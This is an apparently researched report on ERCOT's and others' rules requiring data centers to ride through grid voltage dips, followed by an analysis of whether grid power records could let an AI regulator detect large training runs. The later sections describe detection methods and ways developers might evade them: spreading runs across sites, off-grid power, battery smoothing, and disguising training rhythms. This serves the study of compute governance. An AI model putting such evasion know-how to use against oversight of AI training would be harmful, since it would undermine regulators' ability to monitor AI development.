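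The manufacturer Schneider Electric gave the thresholds for one of its UPS families in slides for NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026). Between 85 and 115 percent of normal voltage, the units run on grid power indefinitely. Between 85 percent and a floor of 50 or 63 percent, depending on the model, they stay on the grid unless they hit their current limit. Below the floor, they switch to batteries, wait for one second of stable voltage and then, by default, take ten seconds to move the load back to the grid. A dip lasting a twentieth of a second can therefore reduce a site's demand for about eleven seconds. A lightly loaded unit reaches its current limit at a lower voltage than a fully loaded one, so identical units can react differently to the same dip.

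Losses that last for hours, like most of the July 2024 loss in Virginia, usually come from dip counters, which Bauer (2025) calls a "3 strikes you're out" scheme. These losses last so long because staff have to switch the site back to grid power by hand.

Cryptocurrency mines disconnect for different reasons, which NERC examined in a review announced in *Incident Review Posted* (NERC, 2026) and summarized in *NERC Releases Incident Reports Highlighting Lessons Learned* (Davies, 2026). Mining machines shut down almost instantly when voltage falls below a certain level, and the extra current they draw before shutting down can trip the site's own protection. A voltage dip on one of the three phases also unbalances the currents, and some relays respond as they would to a short circuit and cut off the whole site. Some cooling equipment disconnected at 96 percent of normal voltage, a level that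 is routine on power grids.

A mine then has to restart its computers, mining software and cooling, which can take a few minutes or much longer. This slow return avoids a sudden surge in demand on the grid. Davies says that mines converting to AI or cloud computing may install UPS units, which would change how they respond to faults.

Whether a data center stays connected seems to depend more on its equipment than on its distance from the fault. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves much of Northern Virginia, told NERC's conference in February 2026 that some data centers had ridden through faults without transferring any load, however close they were. Others belonging to a single company reacted differently to similar voltage dips. This is encouraging because owners can change their equipment and settings.

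### The evidence from Texas

ERCOT had identified at least 26 events since 2023 in which data centers or cryptocurrency mines abruptly disconnected during disturbances, according to the Miami Herald's *Texas grid flags risks as data centers, crypto sites fail voltage tests*, a Reuters story from June 2026. An earlier event, in December 2022, was slightly larger than the Virginia loss of 2024. A transformer failed at a substation in west Texas, and nearly 400 mines, data centers and oil and gas facilities disconnected. Texas lost almost 1,700 MW of demand, about five percent of the total at the time, and 112 MW of generation shut down.

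Most of these events provide little evidence about data centers. ERCOT's slides for NERC's conference list the events since 2023 by type of site. Three involved a single industrial site, one involved oil and gas sites together with cryptocurrency mines, and the rest involved only mines. The record is good evidence that large blocks of computing load can disappear during an ordinary fault. The best evidence about data centers with UPS units comes from Virginia and from simulations.

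*NOGRR Comments* (Bigbee, 2026), ERCOT's reply to its legal critics, describes simulations of computing loads disconnecting during a voltage dip. ERCOT found that if more than 3,200 MW disconnected in one area, the rise in frequency could cause cascading outages. It also found that new transmission equipment could not fully remove the risk.

In May 2026 ERCOT reported on about 20,000 MW of large customers seeking connection and identified four groups that could each cause a loss of more than 5,000 MW under certain faults. These findings came from computer simulations, and no site disconnected, although headlines said the customers had failed tests. The results depend on models supplied by the customers, which may overstate or understate the losses.

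### The loss of 3,800 MW on July 22, 2026

A real event involving data centers in Northern Virginia was soon larger than ERCOT's 3,200 MW limit. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, a wire pulled out of its sleeve on a 230 kV line. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation that includes Dominion's preliminary findings, attributes the failure to overheating caused by improperly tightened bolts. Protection cleared each fault in two to three cycles, as designed, but the line's breakers kept trying to reclose. Dominion's timeline implies six voltage dips in 81 seconds, almost the same pattern as in July 2024.

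Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW at 7:56:33, after the fourth dip, and another 1,099 MW at 7:57:40. According to PJM, voltage rose when the first data centers disconnected, and the high voltage caused others to disconnect too.

The preliminary figures do not fully agree. Dominion's two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but its before-and-after readings show a loss of 3,869 MW. PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. It had already reached that low by 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. Delays in control-room readings or their clocks might explain the mismatch. Until the companies resolve it, high voltage is a plausible but unproven cause of the second wave, since two more dips also came just before Dominion's time for it.

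The loss left PJM with almost 4,000 MW of surplus generation. Power flowing out to neighboring grids rose from about 2,100 MW to 5,300 MW in 30 seconds. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz, a deviation from 60 Hz about twice that of July 2024. PJM turned down power plants and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while NERC's standards allow 30. Automatic controls and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks. Operators also switched on reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power.

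The data centers returned within 30 minutes, much faster than most of the load in 2024. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said they should not have disconnected, because the protection had cleared the faults normally. Neither PJM nor Dominion had identified which settings were responsible when they presented their findings on August 6.

### What ERCOT requires

ERCOT's requirements are in two linked rule changes. NPRR1308, which ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) reproduces, defines which sites the rules cover. It keeps the draft's 50 percent test for a Large Computational Load and names data centers and cryptocurrency mines as examples. ERCOT dropped the earlier name, Large Electronic Load, because "LEL" already stood for "low emergency limit".

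NOGRR282 sets the performance requirements. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) on that rule contains the text that the PUCT approved on July 9. The voltage limits apply where the utility delivers power to the site, or at the shared connection if the site is beside a power plant or battery.

| Voltage, per unit | Minimum time the site must ride through | Consumption during the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
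| Above 1.20 | None | The site may disconnect |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1.0 second | Must stay at its previous level |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | No time limit | Must stay at its previous level |
| 0.80 to below 0.90 | 2.0 seconds | May fall in proportion to voltage |
| 0.50 to below 0.80 | 0.5 seconds | May fall in proportion to voltage, with exceptions |
| 0.35 to below 0.50 | 0.25 seconds | May fall as far as necessary |
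| Below 0.35 | 0.15 seconds | May fall as far as necessary, and cooling may disconnect |

Once voltage rises above 0.90 per unit after a low-voltage disturbance, the site generally has two seconds to return to at least 90 percent of its previous consumption.

The exceptions for voltages between 0.50 and 0.80 depend on when a site signs its agreements and meets the other conditions for connection. Sites that do so by January 1, 2028 should reduce consumption only in proportion to voltage if they can. Those whose equipment cannot do this may cut consumption further and still take two seconds to return. Later sites must keep drawing power or use a faster transfer scheme, which must start returning load within 0.25 seconds of voltage recovering and reach 90 percent within 0.5 seconds.

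A site that stays connected through a voltage dip may draw no more than 150 percent of its normal maximum current, for at most half a second. Until 2028, the rule also lets a site disconnect if voltage stays above 1.08 for five seconds or more and its equipment needs the protection.

*Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements* (Gravois, 2026) traces a separate clause on dip counters to the events in Virginia. If the rule requires a site to survive each dip, the site may not switch to backup power just because it has counted a certain number of them. Equipment that cannot do without a counter must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. The Virginia faults of 2024 and 2026 each produced six dips in just over 80 seconds, so the limit would have narrowly covered both.

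A site must stay connected indefinitely while frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds if it falls as low as 57.5 Hz or rises as high as 63.0 Hz. Outside that wider range it may disconnect. While connected, it should keep its consumption within ten percent of the previous level, unless it has agreed to cut demand when frequency changes. These limits are wide compared with the July 2026 loss, which moved frequency by less than a tenth of a hertz.

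### Which sites are exempt

A site is exempt if, by November 14, 2025, the day ERCOT proposed the rule, it was operating or had ERCOT's written approval to energize. A site still under development can also be exempt, but only if by that date it had signed its connection agreements, provided financial security and told the utility to start building. ERCOT must also have approved the site's connection studies by that date, unless the utility attests that the site did not need them, ERCOT approves the exemption and the site takes power by December 31, 2026. An exempt site loses its exemption if it later makes a modification large enough to fall under ERCOT's process for large-load studies.

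Gravois (2026) reports in *NOGRR Comments* that ERCOT had approved planning studies for 22,073 MW of large load by November 2025, and that much of it could qualify for these exemptions if it met the other conditions. This figure is not directly comparable with the 3,200 MW danger point for one area, because the sites are spread across Texas and some may ride through faults well. Still, the exemptions mean that the rule mainly stops the risk from growing. To contain the existing risk, ERCOT may ask exempt sites to reduce their consumption at times, according to its *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026).

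### Two dips at the 300 MW campus

The hypothetical campus near Abilene has 240 MW of its 300 MW behind UPS units. After a voltage dip, these units wait for five seconds of normal voltage and then take ten seconds to return the load to the grid. In this example, the campus signed its agreements in 2026 and is not exempt.

Lightning strikes a nearby line and cuts the campus's voltage to 40 percent for 60 milliseconds. The rule requires the campus to ride through such a dip for up to 250 milliseconds. It may run its servers on batteries in the meantime, but must draw at least 270 MW again within two seconds of the voltage recovering. With its present settings, it would be drawing only 60 MW by then and would take 13.75 seconds to reach 270 MW. The campus would therefore break the rule, even though its computers never lost power.

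Suppose that a circuit breaker sticks and backup protection needs 400 milliseconds to clear the same fault. At 40 percent voltage, this exceeds the 250-millisecond limit, so the campus may disconnect and has no two-second deadline for returning. However, the rule requires protection to allow ride-through for as long as the equipment can safely tolerate it, so if the equipment can tolerate 400 milliseconds, the owner should not set the protection to disconnect at 250.

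A deeper dip, to 30 percent for 100 milliseconds, would also fall within the rule, but the cooling could disconnect. If all 60 MW of cooling dropped off, ERCOT would subtract that amount from the campus's previous consumption, leaving 240 MW. The campus would then have to return to 90 percent of that, or 216 MW.

### After a failure

A site that fails to ride through a disturbance does not immediately face a penalty. The customer has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find and report the root cause, and another 90 days to submit a correction plan. It must then carry out the approved plan within 180 days, unless ERCOT allows longer. If ERCOT decides in the meantime that the site poses an imminent risk, it can order the site to disconnect until the customer shows that it can comply.

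The root-cause report for the campus should identify the UPS delay, which a substation recorder cannot show, and the correction plan should give the new setting. The utility must also give ERCOT any information it has about the event.

Other records are created before a site connects. In June 2026 ERCOT described tests that require developers of computing sites to show that their models meet the ride-through requirements. A separate validation test compares the model with the actual UPS hardware and the computing load behind it. Customers claiming an exemption must also prove they qualify, so ERCOT should have dated agreements, approvals and utility attestations.

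The record will still be incomplete. NOGRR282 restricts protection settings but does not itself require every owner to file a full list of them, so ERCOT will learn of many only through models or after a failure. The rule does not require exempt sites to investigate a loss. For covered sites, the deadlines start only when ERCOT notices a failure and asks for a report. ERCOT expects to spend $600,000 to $750,000 a year on staff for the rule, which suggests it takes this work seriously.

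### The dispute over the technical limits

The Data Center Coalition, an industry association that had helped NERC understand the 2024 event, asked ERCOT for more time and looser limits. The table compares ERCOT's earlier drafts, the coalition's March requests in *NOGRR Comments* (Poursoltan, 2026), and the final rule.

| Subject | ERCOT's earlier draft | Coalition's request | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
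| Deepest dips | 0.15 seconds below 0.20 | 0.02 seconds below 0.35 | 0.15 seconds below 0.35 |
| Voltage of 1.10 to 1.20 | 2.0 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Lowest frequency | 57.0 Hz | 57.5 Hz | 57.5 Hz |
| Current during a dip | 125 percent of maximum | 150 percent | 150 percent for up to 0.5 seconds |
| Cooling equipment | Same limits as computing | Separate limits, or apply the rule to 70 percent of the load | May disconnect below 0.35 |
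| Dip counters | Banned for dips the site must survive | Allowed if coordinated with line reclosing | Allowed where equipment needs them, after at least six dips in 90 seconds |
| Exemption date | November 14, 2025 | June 30, 2026 | November 14, 2025 |

In the dispute over the deepest dips, the coalition estimated that more than 90 percent of transmission faults leave a site's voltage above 0.35, and argued that the rest were a corner case. But circuit breakers commonly need two to four cycles, or 33 to 67 milliseconds, to clear a fault. A limit of 20 milliseconds would therefore have excused sites from staying connected through nearly every dip below 0.35, including those of that depth in Virginia in 2024. Gravois replied that ERCOT has to plan for a severe fault beside a cluster of data centers, because one such fault could remove more load than the grid can stand to lose. That risk is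 a better guide than the share of faults that cause deep dips, since a rare fault in the wrong place can do the most damage.

ERCOT compromised more on cooling. It had not seen much cooling equipment disconnect in typical events, but developers worried about the motor drives during deep voltage dips. The coalition wanted to exclude cooling or apply the rule to about 70 percent of a site's load. ERCOT refused because the excluded load would add to the total loss, but it excused cooling only when voltage falls below 0.35 per unit.

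The coalition warned that long exposure to high voltage could damage power supplies, corrupt data and cause fires. ERCOT answered that when some sites disconnect during a voltage dip, voltage can then rise and force others to disconnect. PJM's account of July 22, four months after the exchange, describes the same sequence. If further investigation confirms that account, ERCOT was right to resist the half-second limit.

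ERCOT also agreed to remove a reference to "positive sequence" voltage, a value that combines all three phases, so that sites could use protection that measures each phase separately. If a fault cuts one phase to 20 percent of normal voltage and leaves the others unchanged, the combined value falls only to about 73 percent. The site would have had to stay connected for 500 milliseconds under the old measure, but apparently only 150 under the new one.

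Technology companies said that the rule could cost them billions of dollars, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency miners, argued that sites would have to redesign or replace equipment. Schneider's conference slides suggest that some sites can avoid this with new firmware. The company's UPS units would then share the load between grid and batteries during moderate voltage dips and return to 90 percent of their power within 0.3 seconds of the voltage recovering. If they perform as described, they would meet every row of ERCOT's voltage table. But the firmware covers only Schneider's products and doesn't help cooling drives or mines without UPS units, so the cost will vary greatly between sites.

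### Can ERCOT regulate its customers?

Texas Industrial Energy Consumers (TIEC), an association of large industrial customers, challenged ERCOT's right to impose the rule. It wanted ERCOT to issue guidance and leave binding requirements to the utilities. Bigbee's reply describes the arguments of TIEC and the Texas Blockchain Council to rebut them, so it may not present them at their strongest.

The critics mainly argued that the legislature had not given ERCOT power over customers. Section 39.151(j) of the state's Public Utility Regulatory Act lists the companies that must obey ERCOT's rules, including utilities, power producers and electricity retailers, but does not mention customers. TIEC also pointed out that a 2023 bill on registering cryptocurrency mines had covered more types of customer before the legislature narrowed it. TIEC added that if ERCOT could regulate any customer in the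 name of reliability, it could tell homeowners which air conditioners to buy.

ERCOT relies on another part of the same section, which requires it to "ensure the reliability and adequacy of the regional electrical network". Bigbee argues that the list in 39.151(j) names companies that must obey ERCOT but does not exempt everyone else. Market representatives called qualified scheduling entities are not on the list either, yet they have followed ERCOT's reliability rules since the market began. He also cites section 39.151(l), which forbids ERCOT to disrupt certain industrial processes except to the minimum extent that reliability requires. The legislature would hardly have needed this limit if ERCOT had no power over industrial customers.

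Bigbee responds to the argument about the 2023 bill by saying that Texas courts give little weight to language that legislators delete. He calls the air-conditioner example a straw man because home cooling does not pose the same risk to the grid. Individual utilities are also poorly placed to set the rules, because frequency is shared across the whole ERCOT grid and no single utility is responsible for it.

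ERCOT's reading fits the section as a whole better. Its examples of existing practice are less conclusive, because they show that regulators have accepted ERCOT's authority over companies outside the list, but not that a court has upheld it.

The power company Vistra, the developer Intersect Power and the Texas Blockchain Council argued that the rule was unlawfully retroactive because it changed the terms for projects that had made commitments before it took effect but missed the exemption date. Vistra proposed moving that date to July 10, 2026. ERCOT replied that the rule governs only how sites behave after it takes effect, and that nobody could reasonably expect a serious reliability risk to remain unregulated forever.

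ERCOT also had a practical reason to keep the date. Bigbee estimated that moving it to mid-April 2026 would exempt at least another 10,000 MW of computing load. In March, Gravois had counted only 3,584 MW of large load whose studies ERCOT had approved since November. His count left out projects that had not gone through the formal study process, which may explain part of the gap. Both figures exceed 3,200 MW, the amount ERCOT considers dangerous if concentrated in one area.

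ERCOT's Technical Advisory Committee recommended the rule on April 29. Only the industrial gas company Air Liquide and the steelmaker CMC Steel opposed it, and neither explained its vote. The rule does not cover their plants, but ERCOT has said it intends to propose ride-through requirements for other large loads too, which would give both companies a reason to oppose this one. ERCOT's board approved the rule unanimously on June 2, and the PUCT later approved it 5-0. TIEC filed a motion to intervene the day before the PUCT's vote, but no lawsuit against the rule seems to have become public by early December 2026.

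### NERC's and PJM's plans

NERC's Large Load Working Group published a draft white paper on July 30, 2026 that proposes a national minimum for ride-through and for how quickly computing sites return to normal consumption. Regions could impose stricter limits where their studies showed a need. Wharton expected the requirements to become part of a reliability standard in 2027. The standard would still need to pass an industry ballot, receive FERC's approval and go through an implementation period before any data center had to comply.

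In the meantime, Virginia has a partial requirement from Dominion, which revises its connection requirements every six months and does not need the consensus process that regional grid operators use. By February 2026, Dominion required customers above 50 MW to survive six dips of 50 to 70 milliseconds each without switching to long-term backup power. It also required meters at every connection that could supply a site, because it had found that substation measurements could not show how each data center behaved. The July loss shows that many sites in its area still did not meet the ride-through requirement. Some of them probably connected before Dominion introduced it.

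PJM began considering its own ride-through requirements after that loss and submitted a proposal on computational loads to FERC in November, as Patel reported. PJM had faced a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose inverters also disconnected during minor disturbances, and had responded with voluntary guidelines in 2019. PJM's David Souder said the requirements for data centers needed to be in place "before the load comes on the system". If the proposal covers only new connections, the sites that disconnected in July could keep their present settings.

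## What these records can and cannot show about AI training

An AI regulator, meaning any public body that oversees advanced AI development, would want to know where companies train large models, which companies these are, and how much computation they use. Grid bodies will collect records on large computing sites for their own purposes, and a regulator could try to reuse them. The case for doing so has four premises:

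1. Large training runs happen at sites that the grid rules cover.
2. The records identify each site and the company responsible for it.
3. The records distinguish training from other computing.
4. The records are accurate enough to act on.

A regulator needs all of this to be true to prove a violation, but not to compile a list of companies to question.

### From megawatts to operations

AI laws measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, while grid rules measure a site in megawatts. Two formulas connect them:

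accelerators = site power / power per accelerator

total operations = accelerators × peak speed × utilization × time

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as a GPU. Its power here includes its share of the site's cooling and other equipment. Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Suppose a site draws 50 MW, each accelerator needs 1.5 kW and has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, utilization is 40 percent, and the run lasts 90 days. The site then has about 33,000 accelerators, which together perform about 10²⁶ operations over the run.

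These inputs roughly describe Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia rates its DGX H100 server, which holds eight of them, at 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip before cooling. If performance per watt has since grown by a factor of 1.6 each year, 2026 chips would perform about 6.6 times as many operations per watt, and a 50 MW site full of them would perform nearly 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Many sites still run older chips, so most sites probably fall between the two figures.

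*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the compute thresholds in current law. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A US executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ until it lapsed in January 2025. Thresholds in proposed international agreements vary more widely. Of the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and two would ban it above 10²⁷.

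| Operations | Where the threshold appears | Time needed at 50 MW, H100s | Time needed at 50 MW, 2026 trend | Power needed for a 90-day run, H100s | Power needed for a 90-day run, 2026 trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Proposed international ban | 21 hours | 3 hours | 0.5 MW | 0.07 MW |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 9 days | 1.3 days | 5 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 10²⁶ | California SB 53; lapsed US order | 87 days | 13 days | 48 MW | 7 MW |
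| 10²⁷ | Two proposed bans | 2.4 years | 4.3 months | 480 MW | 74 MW |

NERC's 50 MW threshold closely matches California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a 90-day run on H100s. This is a coincidence, since NERC chose its figure for the amount of load it covers. The match was also never exact, because NERC counts connected load rather than actual demand, and the thresholds no longer match for better chips. If the assumed trend is right, a 7 MW site could reach 10²⁶ operations in the same 90 days, and a site of less than 1 MW could reach the European threshold.

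The leading developers train at larger sites. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), AI training campuses now range from 300 MW to 10 GW, and some 2 GW sites are partly operating. A 300 MW campus is six times NERC's threshold and, with H100s, could perform 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Rahman quotes estimates by the research organization Epoch AI of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. The grid rules would therefore cover the sites of the largest runs, if those sites use the grid, but would miss many sites that could train a model large enough to fall under the EU's or California's law.

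### Runs that the registry would miss

A developer can also spread one run over several sites. Rahman cites a study of 23 large data centers linked by 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable, with a combined draw of 10 GW. At an average of about 435 MW, each would easily qualify for registration. But the registry would list 23 separate sites without showing that they were training the same model. To compare such a run with a legal threshold, a regulator would need the developer's own records to add up the operations at every site.

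Spreading a run over sites too small to register is harder, because the sites have to exchange results over slower connections. Rahman's simulations suggest that it is feasible but wasteful. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training across several clusters from decentralized training, in which a community of volunteers contributes the computing. Both make runs harder to detect, but a decentralized run might have no site worth registering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a run among cloud providers to splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules, and warns that the largest runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. The size of the new campuses shows that this had not happened by 2026.

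Sites that generate their own power are a more immediate gap, because developers have commercial reasons to build them. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) studies off-grid supply for AI data centers across the continental United States. As its title suggests, the main attraction is speed, since these sites need not wait years for a grid connection. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a fairly straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale.

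A site can also use grid power and on-site generation together. If the 300 MW campus near Abilene ran 200 MW of gas turbines, the utility's meter would show only 100 MW. A regulator who applied the formulas to that reading would underestimate the campus's computation by two-thirds. The planning data should include the turbines, so the regulator would need to read it together with the meter data.

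### Finding the site and the company

Large sites are hard to hide even without a registry. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier that searched satellite images for data centers. In their sample, it found every data center above 10 MW, mostly because of the cooling equipment, and missed all the smaller ones. NERC's threshold is five times higher, so its registry would probably reveal few sites that a determined regulator could not find in satellite images.

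The registry would be more useful for linking companies to sites. Epoch AI had used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. NERC's records would supply a location and a responsible company for each covered site in its territory.

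The registered company may be the landlord or a cloud provider, as in the rented building example. California's law applies to the developer, so a regulator would still need the lease or the cloud contract to identify that developer.

### How training differs from other loads

Utility bills do not show whether a site is a training cluster or a cryptocurrency mine. Both draw a lot of power day and night with little variation, as do some smelters, paper mills and chip factories. NERC's definition would exclude the smelters but not the mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a federal count of 137 US mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, the largest about 500 MW.

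Training looks different at a finer time scale because its accelerators calculate and exchange results in a shared cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models each cycle, or iteration, as lasting about 0.7 to 2 seconds. In this model, the accelerators calculate for 55 to 80 percent of that time, and their power falls by about 30 percent while they exchange results. If all 240 MW of servers at the Abilene campus trained one AI model together, the campus's demand would swing by about 72 MW roughly once a second.

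Inference usually lacks this shared rhythm, because serving systems add and remove users' requests at every step. A cryptocurrency mine should lack it too, because its machines do not wait for one another. Inference also leaves more of the hardware's rated power unused. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino et al., 2026) reports older measurements from cloud data centers in which training peaked within about 3 percent of the hardware's maximum rating, while inference left about 21 percent unused. A utility could use that difference only if it knew the rating of the installed chips.

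The contrast is weaker in practice than in theory. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) finds that coordinated inference, as well as training, can produce fast swings across many machines at once. It also reports that a data center load in Dominion's territory produced sustained oscillations of 14.7 to 14.8 Hz in 2022 and 2023, far faster than the training cycle. Data centers can evidently cause measurable oscillations on the grid, but an oscillation alone does not show what the computers are doing.

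A data center's total energy use does not show whether it is training AI models or running inference. Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it, because training also requires working out how to adjust the model, which takes twice as much computation as producing an output. But a utility does not know how much text a data center processed, so the same megawatt-hours could come from training on some amount of text or running inference on about three times as much.

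### What researchers have measured

The best measurements come from inside the server. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. The most recognizable sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model.

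The result held with only one sample in 256. That is still about 39,000 samples a second, 1,300 times the 30 a second that ERCOT requires of phasor measurement units. The experiment also measured a single chip, so the signal did not have to pass through power supplies and transformers or mix with the signals of thousands of other chips. It shows that training leaves a physical trace, but not that anyone could detect that trace at a substation.

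Kimpson, Baker and Graham tackled the substation problem, though only in simulation. Their method looks for a training rhythm that drifts over time, since a slow chip or a congested network can lengthen every cycle. It cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

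*V* = (1/*N*) × [Σ *L*ⱼ − Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|]

*N* is the number of frames. *L*ⱼ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much the chosen frequency in frame *j* stands out from the others, and *k*ⱼ is the position of that frequency on a grid with steps of 0.0625 Hz. The second sum penalizes jumps, so a real rhythm that drifts slowly scores higher than a path through random noise, which must jump repeatedly to reach strong frequencies.

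The method detected at least 96 percent of ordinary training runs from a single five-minute window, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A day has 288 windows, so a regulator that reacted to each window separately would get about three false alarms a day from an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows, which cut the false-alarm rate to roughly 0.1 percent over a whole day.

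They also simulated eight ways an operator might disguise the rhythm. Most failed. The most effective one escaped detection in 13 percent of day-long runs, but in small-scale tests, training an equally good model with it took 93 percent more computation. If the increase is similar for the largest runs, which nobody has tested, few developers would want to use this method.

False positives are a bigger problem, because the method detects a regular cycle and other work can have one too. The simulations included five loads that were not training, among them a periodic stream of inference requests and an oscillating power controller. Three classifiers more elaborate than this method labeled each of the five as training at least 97 percent of the time. Real facilities might also produce cycles that the simulations left out, and the team built its own model of inference without checking it against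 measured traces.

### Which grid records are fast enough

The simulated meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, and at one every two seconds it was no better than chance. Most of the records in Texas do not meet these requirements.

| Record in Texas | Detail | Could it show a one-second rhythm? |
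|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | One total every 15 minutes | No |
| Control-room telemetry | One reading every 4 to 10 seconds | No |
| Fault recorder | 960 samples a second, but for as little as one second | No, unless it records for much longer |
| Phasor measurement unit | At least 30 readings a second, continuously | Yes, if nothing has smoothed the load |

Where ERCOT has ordered a phasor unit, five minutes of its readings would be enough to run the detection method, if someone requested them within the 20-day retention period. NERC's proposed dynamic recorders might also work, depending on their sampling rate and on whether they record continuously or only around disturbances.

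Grid operators could thus hold a continuous recording of a training run without having looked at it for that purpose. Nobody seems to have published a test of the method on such recordings, so its accuracy on a real campus is unknown.

### Why smoothing may hide the pattern

Grid operators want to avoid the swings in demand that would help a regulator, because rapid changes can disturb voltage and frequency. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that some proposed data centers have been turned down because of the instability that training could cause, and *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) calls load smoothing a critical requirement for such sites. Developers therefore have good reasons other than secrecy to flatten their demand.

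Data centers can smooth fluctuations in their power demand with the software that schedules the work, the GPUs' own power controls, or batteries in the racks. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes these options and proposed conditions for grid connection, which would limit how much a site's demand may oscillate at particular frequencies. A data center that met a strict limit of this kind would remove much of the evidence that it was training a model.

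EasyRider is itself a prototype of such a system. It combines capacitors and inductors, which absorb the fastest changes, with batteries for the slower ones. When a rack's power suddenly fell by 80 percent, the grid saw a gradual decline over tens of seconds. A rough calculation indicates what this would do to a training rhythm. A simple filter reduces an oscillation of frequency *f* to the fraction

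1 / √(1 + (2π*fT*)²)

where *T* is the filter's time constant. With *T* at 10 seconds, the filter spreads a sudden change over about 30 seconds and cuts a one-second oscillation to about one sixty-third of its size. The Abilene campus's 72 MW swing would shrink to little more than 1 MW, on top of a total load of 300 MW. A precise meter might still pick that up, but ordinary changes in cooling could easily mask it.

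Some smoothing is less thorough. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, halving the signal around the training frequency barely affected detection, but removing 90 percent or more of it near the middle of the usual range cut detection to between 45 and 63 percent. Current systems may also perform worse than their designers hoped, since *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) still describes high-performance battery smoothing as an open problem.

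A regulator could avoid the batteries' smoothing effect by measuring power between the batteries and the chips. It could also meter the batteries themselves, which must charge and discharge in time with the training cycle to cancel it. Both meters would be inside the data center, though, and neither CLO-003 nor ERCOT's recorder rules would require them.

### One meter, many tenants

A campus meter records only the total power drawn behind it. If one tenant trains a model while another serves users, the meter shows their combined load, including the cooling for both. Training can still be detectable in that total. In the simulations, the method still raised the alarm when the main run's share fell to 20 percent, although the rest came from smaller training jobs that had their own rhythms.

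Attributing the detected rhythm is harder, because it could come from either tenant, or from a small job that adjusts an existing model and falls far below any legal threshold. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify which run produced a rhythm or how large that run is. Separate meters for each building would help on a campus where tenants rent whole buildings, but not in a cloud data center where customers share the same halls and may change from week to week.

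### What the owner declares

The simplest way to learn whether a site trains AI is to ask its owner, which gives a more direct answer than any electrical measurement. The entry on expected uses under CLO-001 could reveal this, although the declared share of computing equipment would not. The entry would be more likely to do so if planners adopted the percentage breakdown in NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), the May alert.

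The answer is also vague, because "AI training, 100 percent" could describe one run of 10²⁷ operations or a thousand small ones. The entry would not include the developer's name, the model or the dates. It describes what the owner expects the site to do, which can change. Regular updates are due only every 13 months, so a 90-day run could begin and end between two filings.

Owners currently have little reason to lie to a grid planner about whether a facility is used for AI training, because the planner only uses the answer to adjust a simulation. That would change if the answer could also prompt an inspection by an AI regulator. Some owners might then describe only the electrical behavior of their equipment and not its purpose, which the August draft appears to allow. Reusing the declarations for AI oversight could therefore make them less informative to both regulators and grid planners.

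A regulator could check declared workloads against electrical measurements. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on one H200 GPU. He recorded the chip's current while it ran inference or was idle, and used those recordings to train a detector to flag anything that looked different. The detector needed no examples of forbidden work. When he alternated inference with hidden training, it caught all 188 training episodes he scored, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

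The detector's weak point was its reliance on reference recordings to set the alarm threshold. When training made up about 5 percent of those recordings, the detector missed one form of hidden training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would have to be sure that the data center's operator was doing only the declared work while the reference was recorded. A grid operator has no such reference for any data center, and a recording of a whole campus would go out of date whenever the mix of tenants changed.

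### How well energy measures computation

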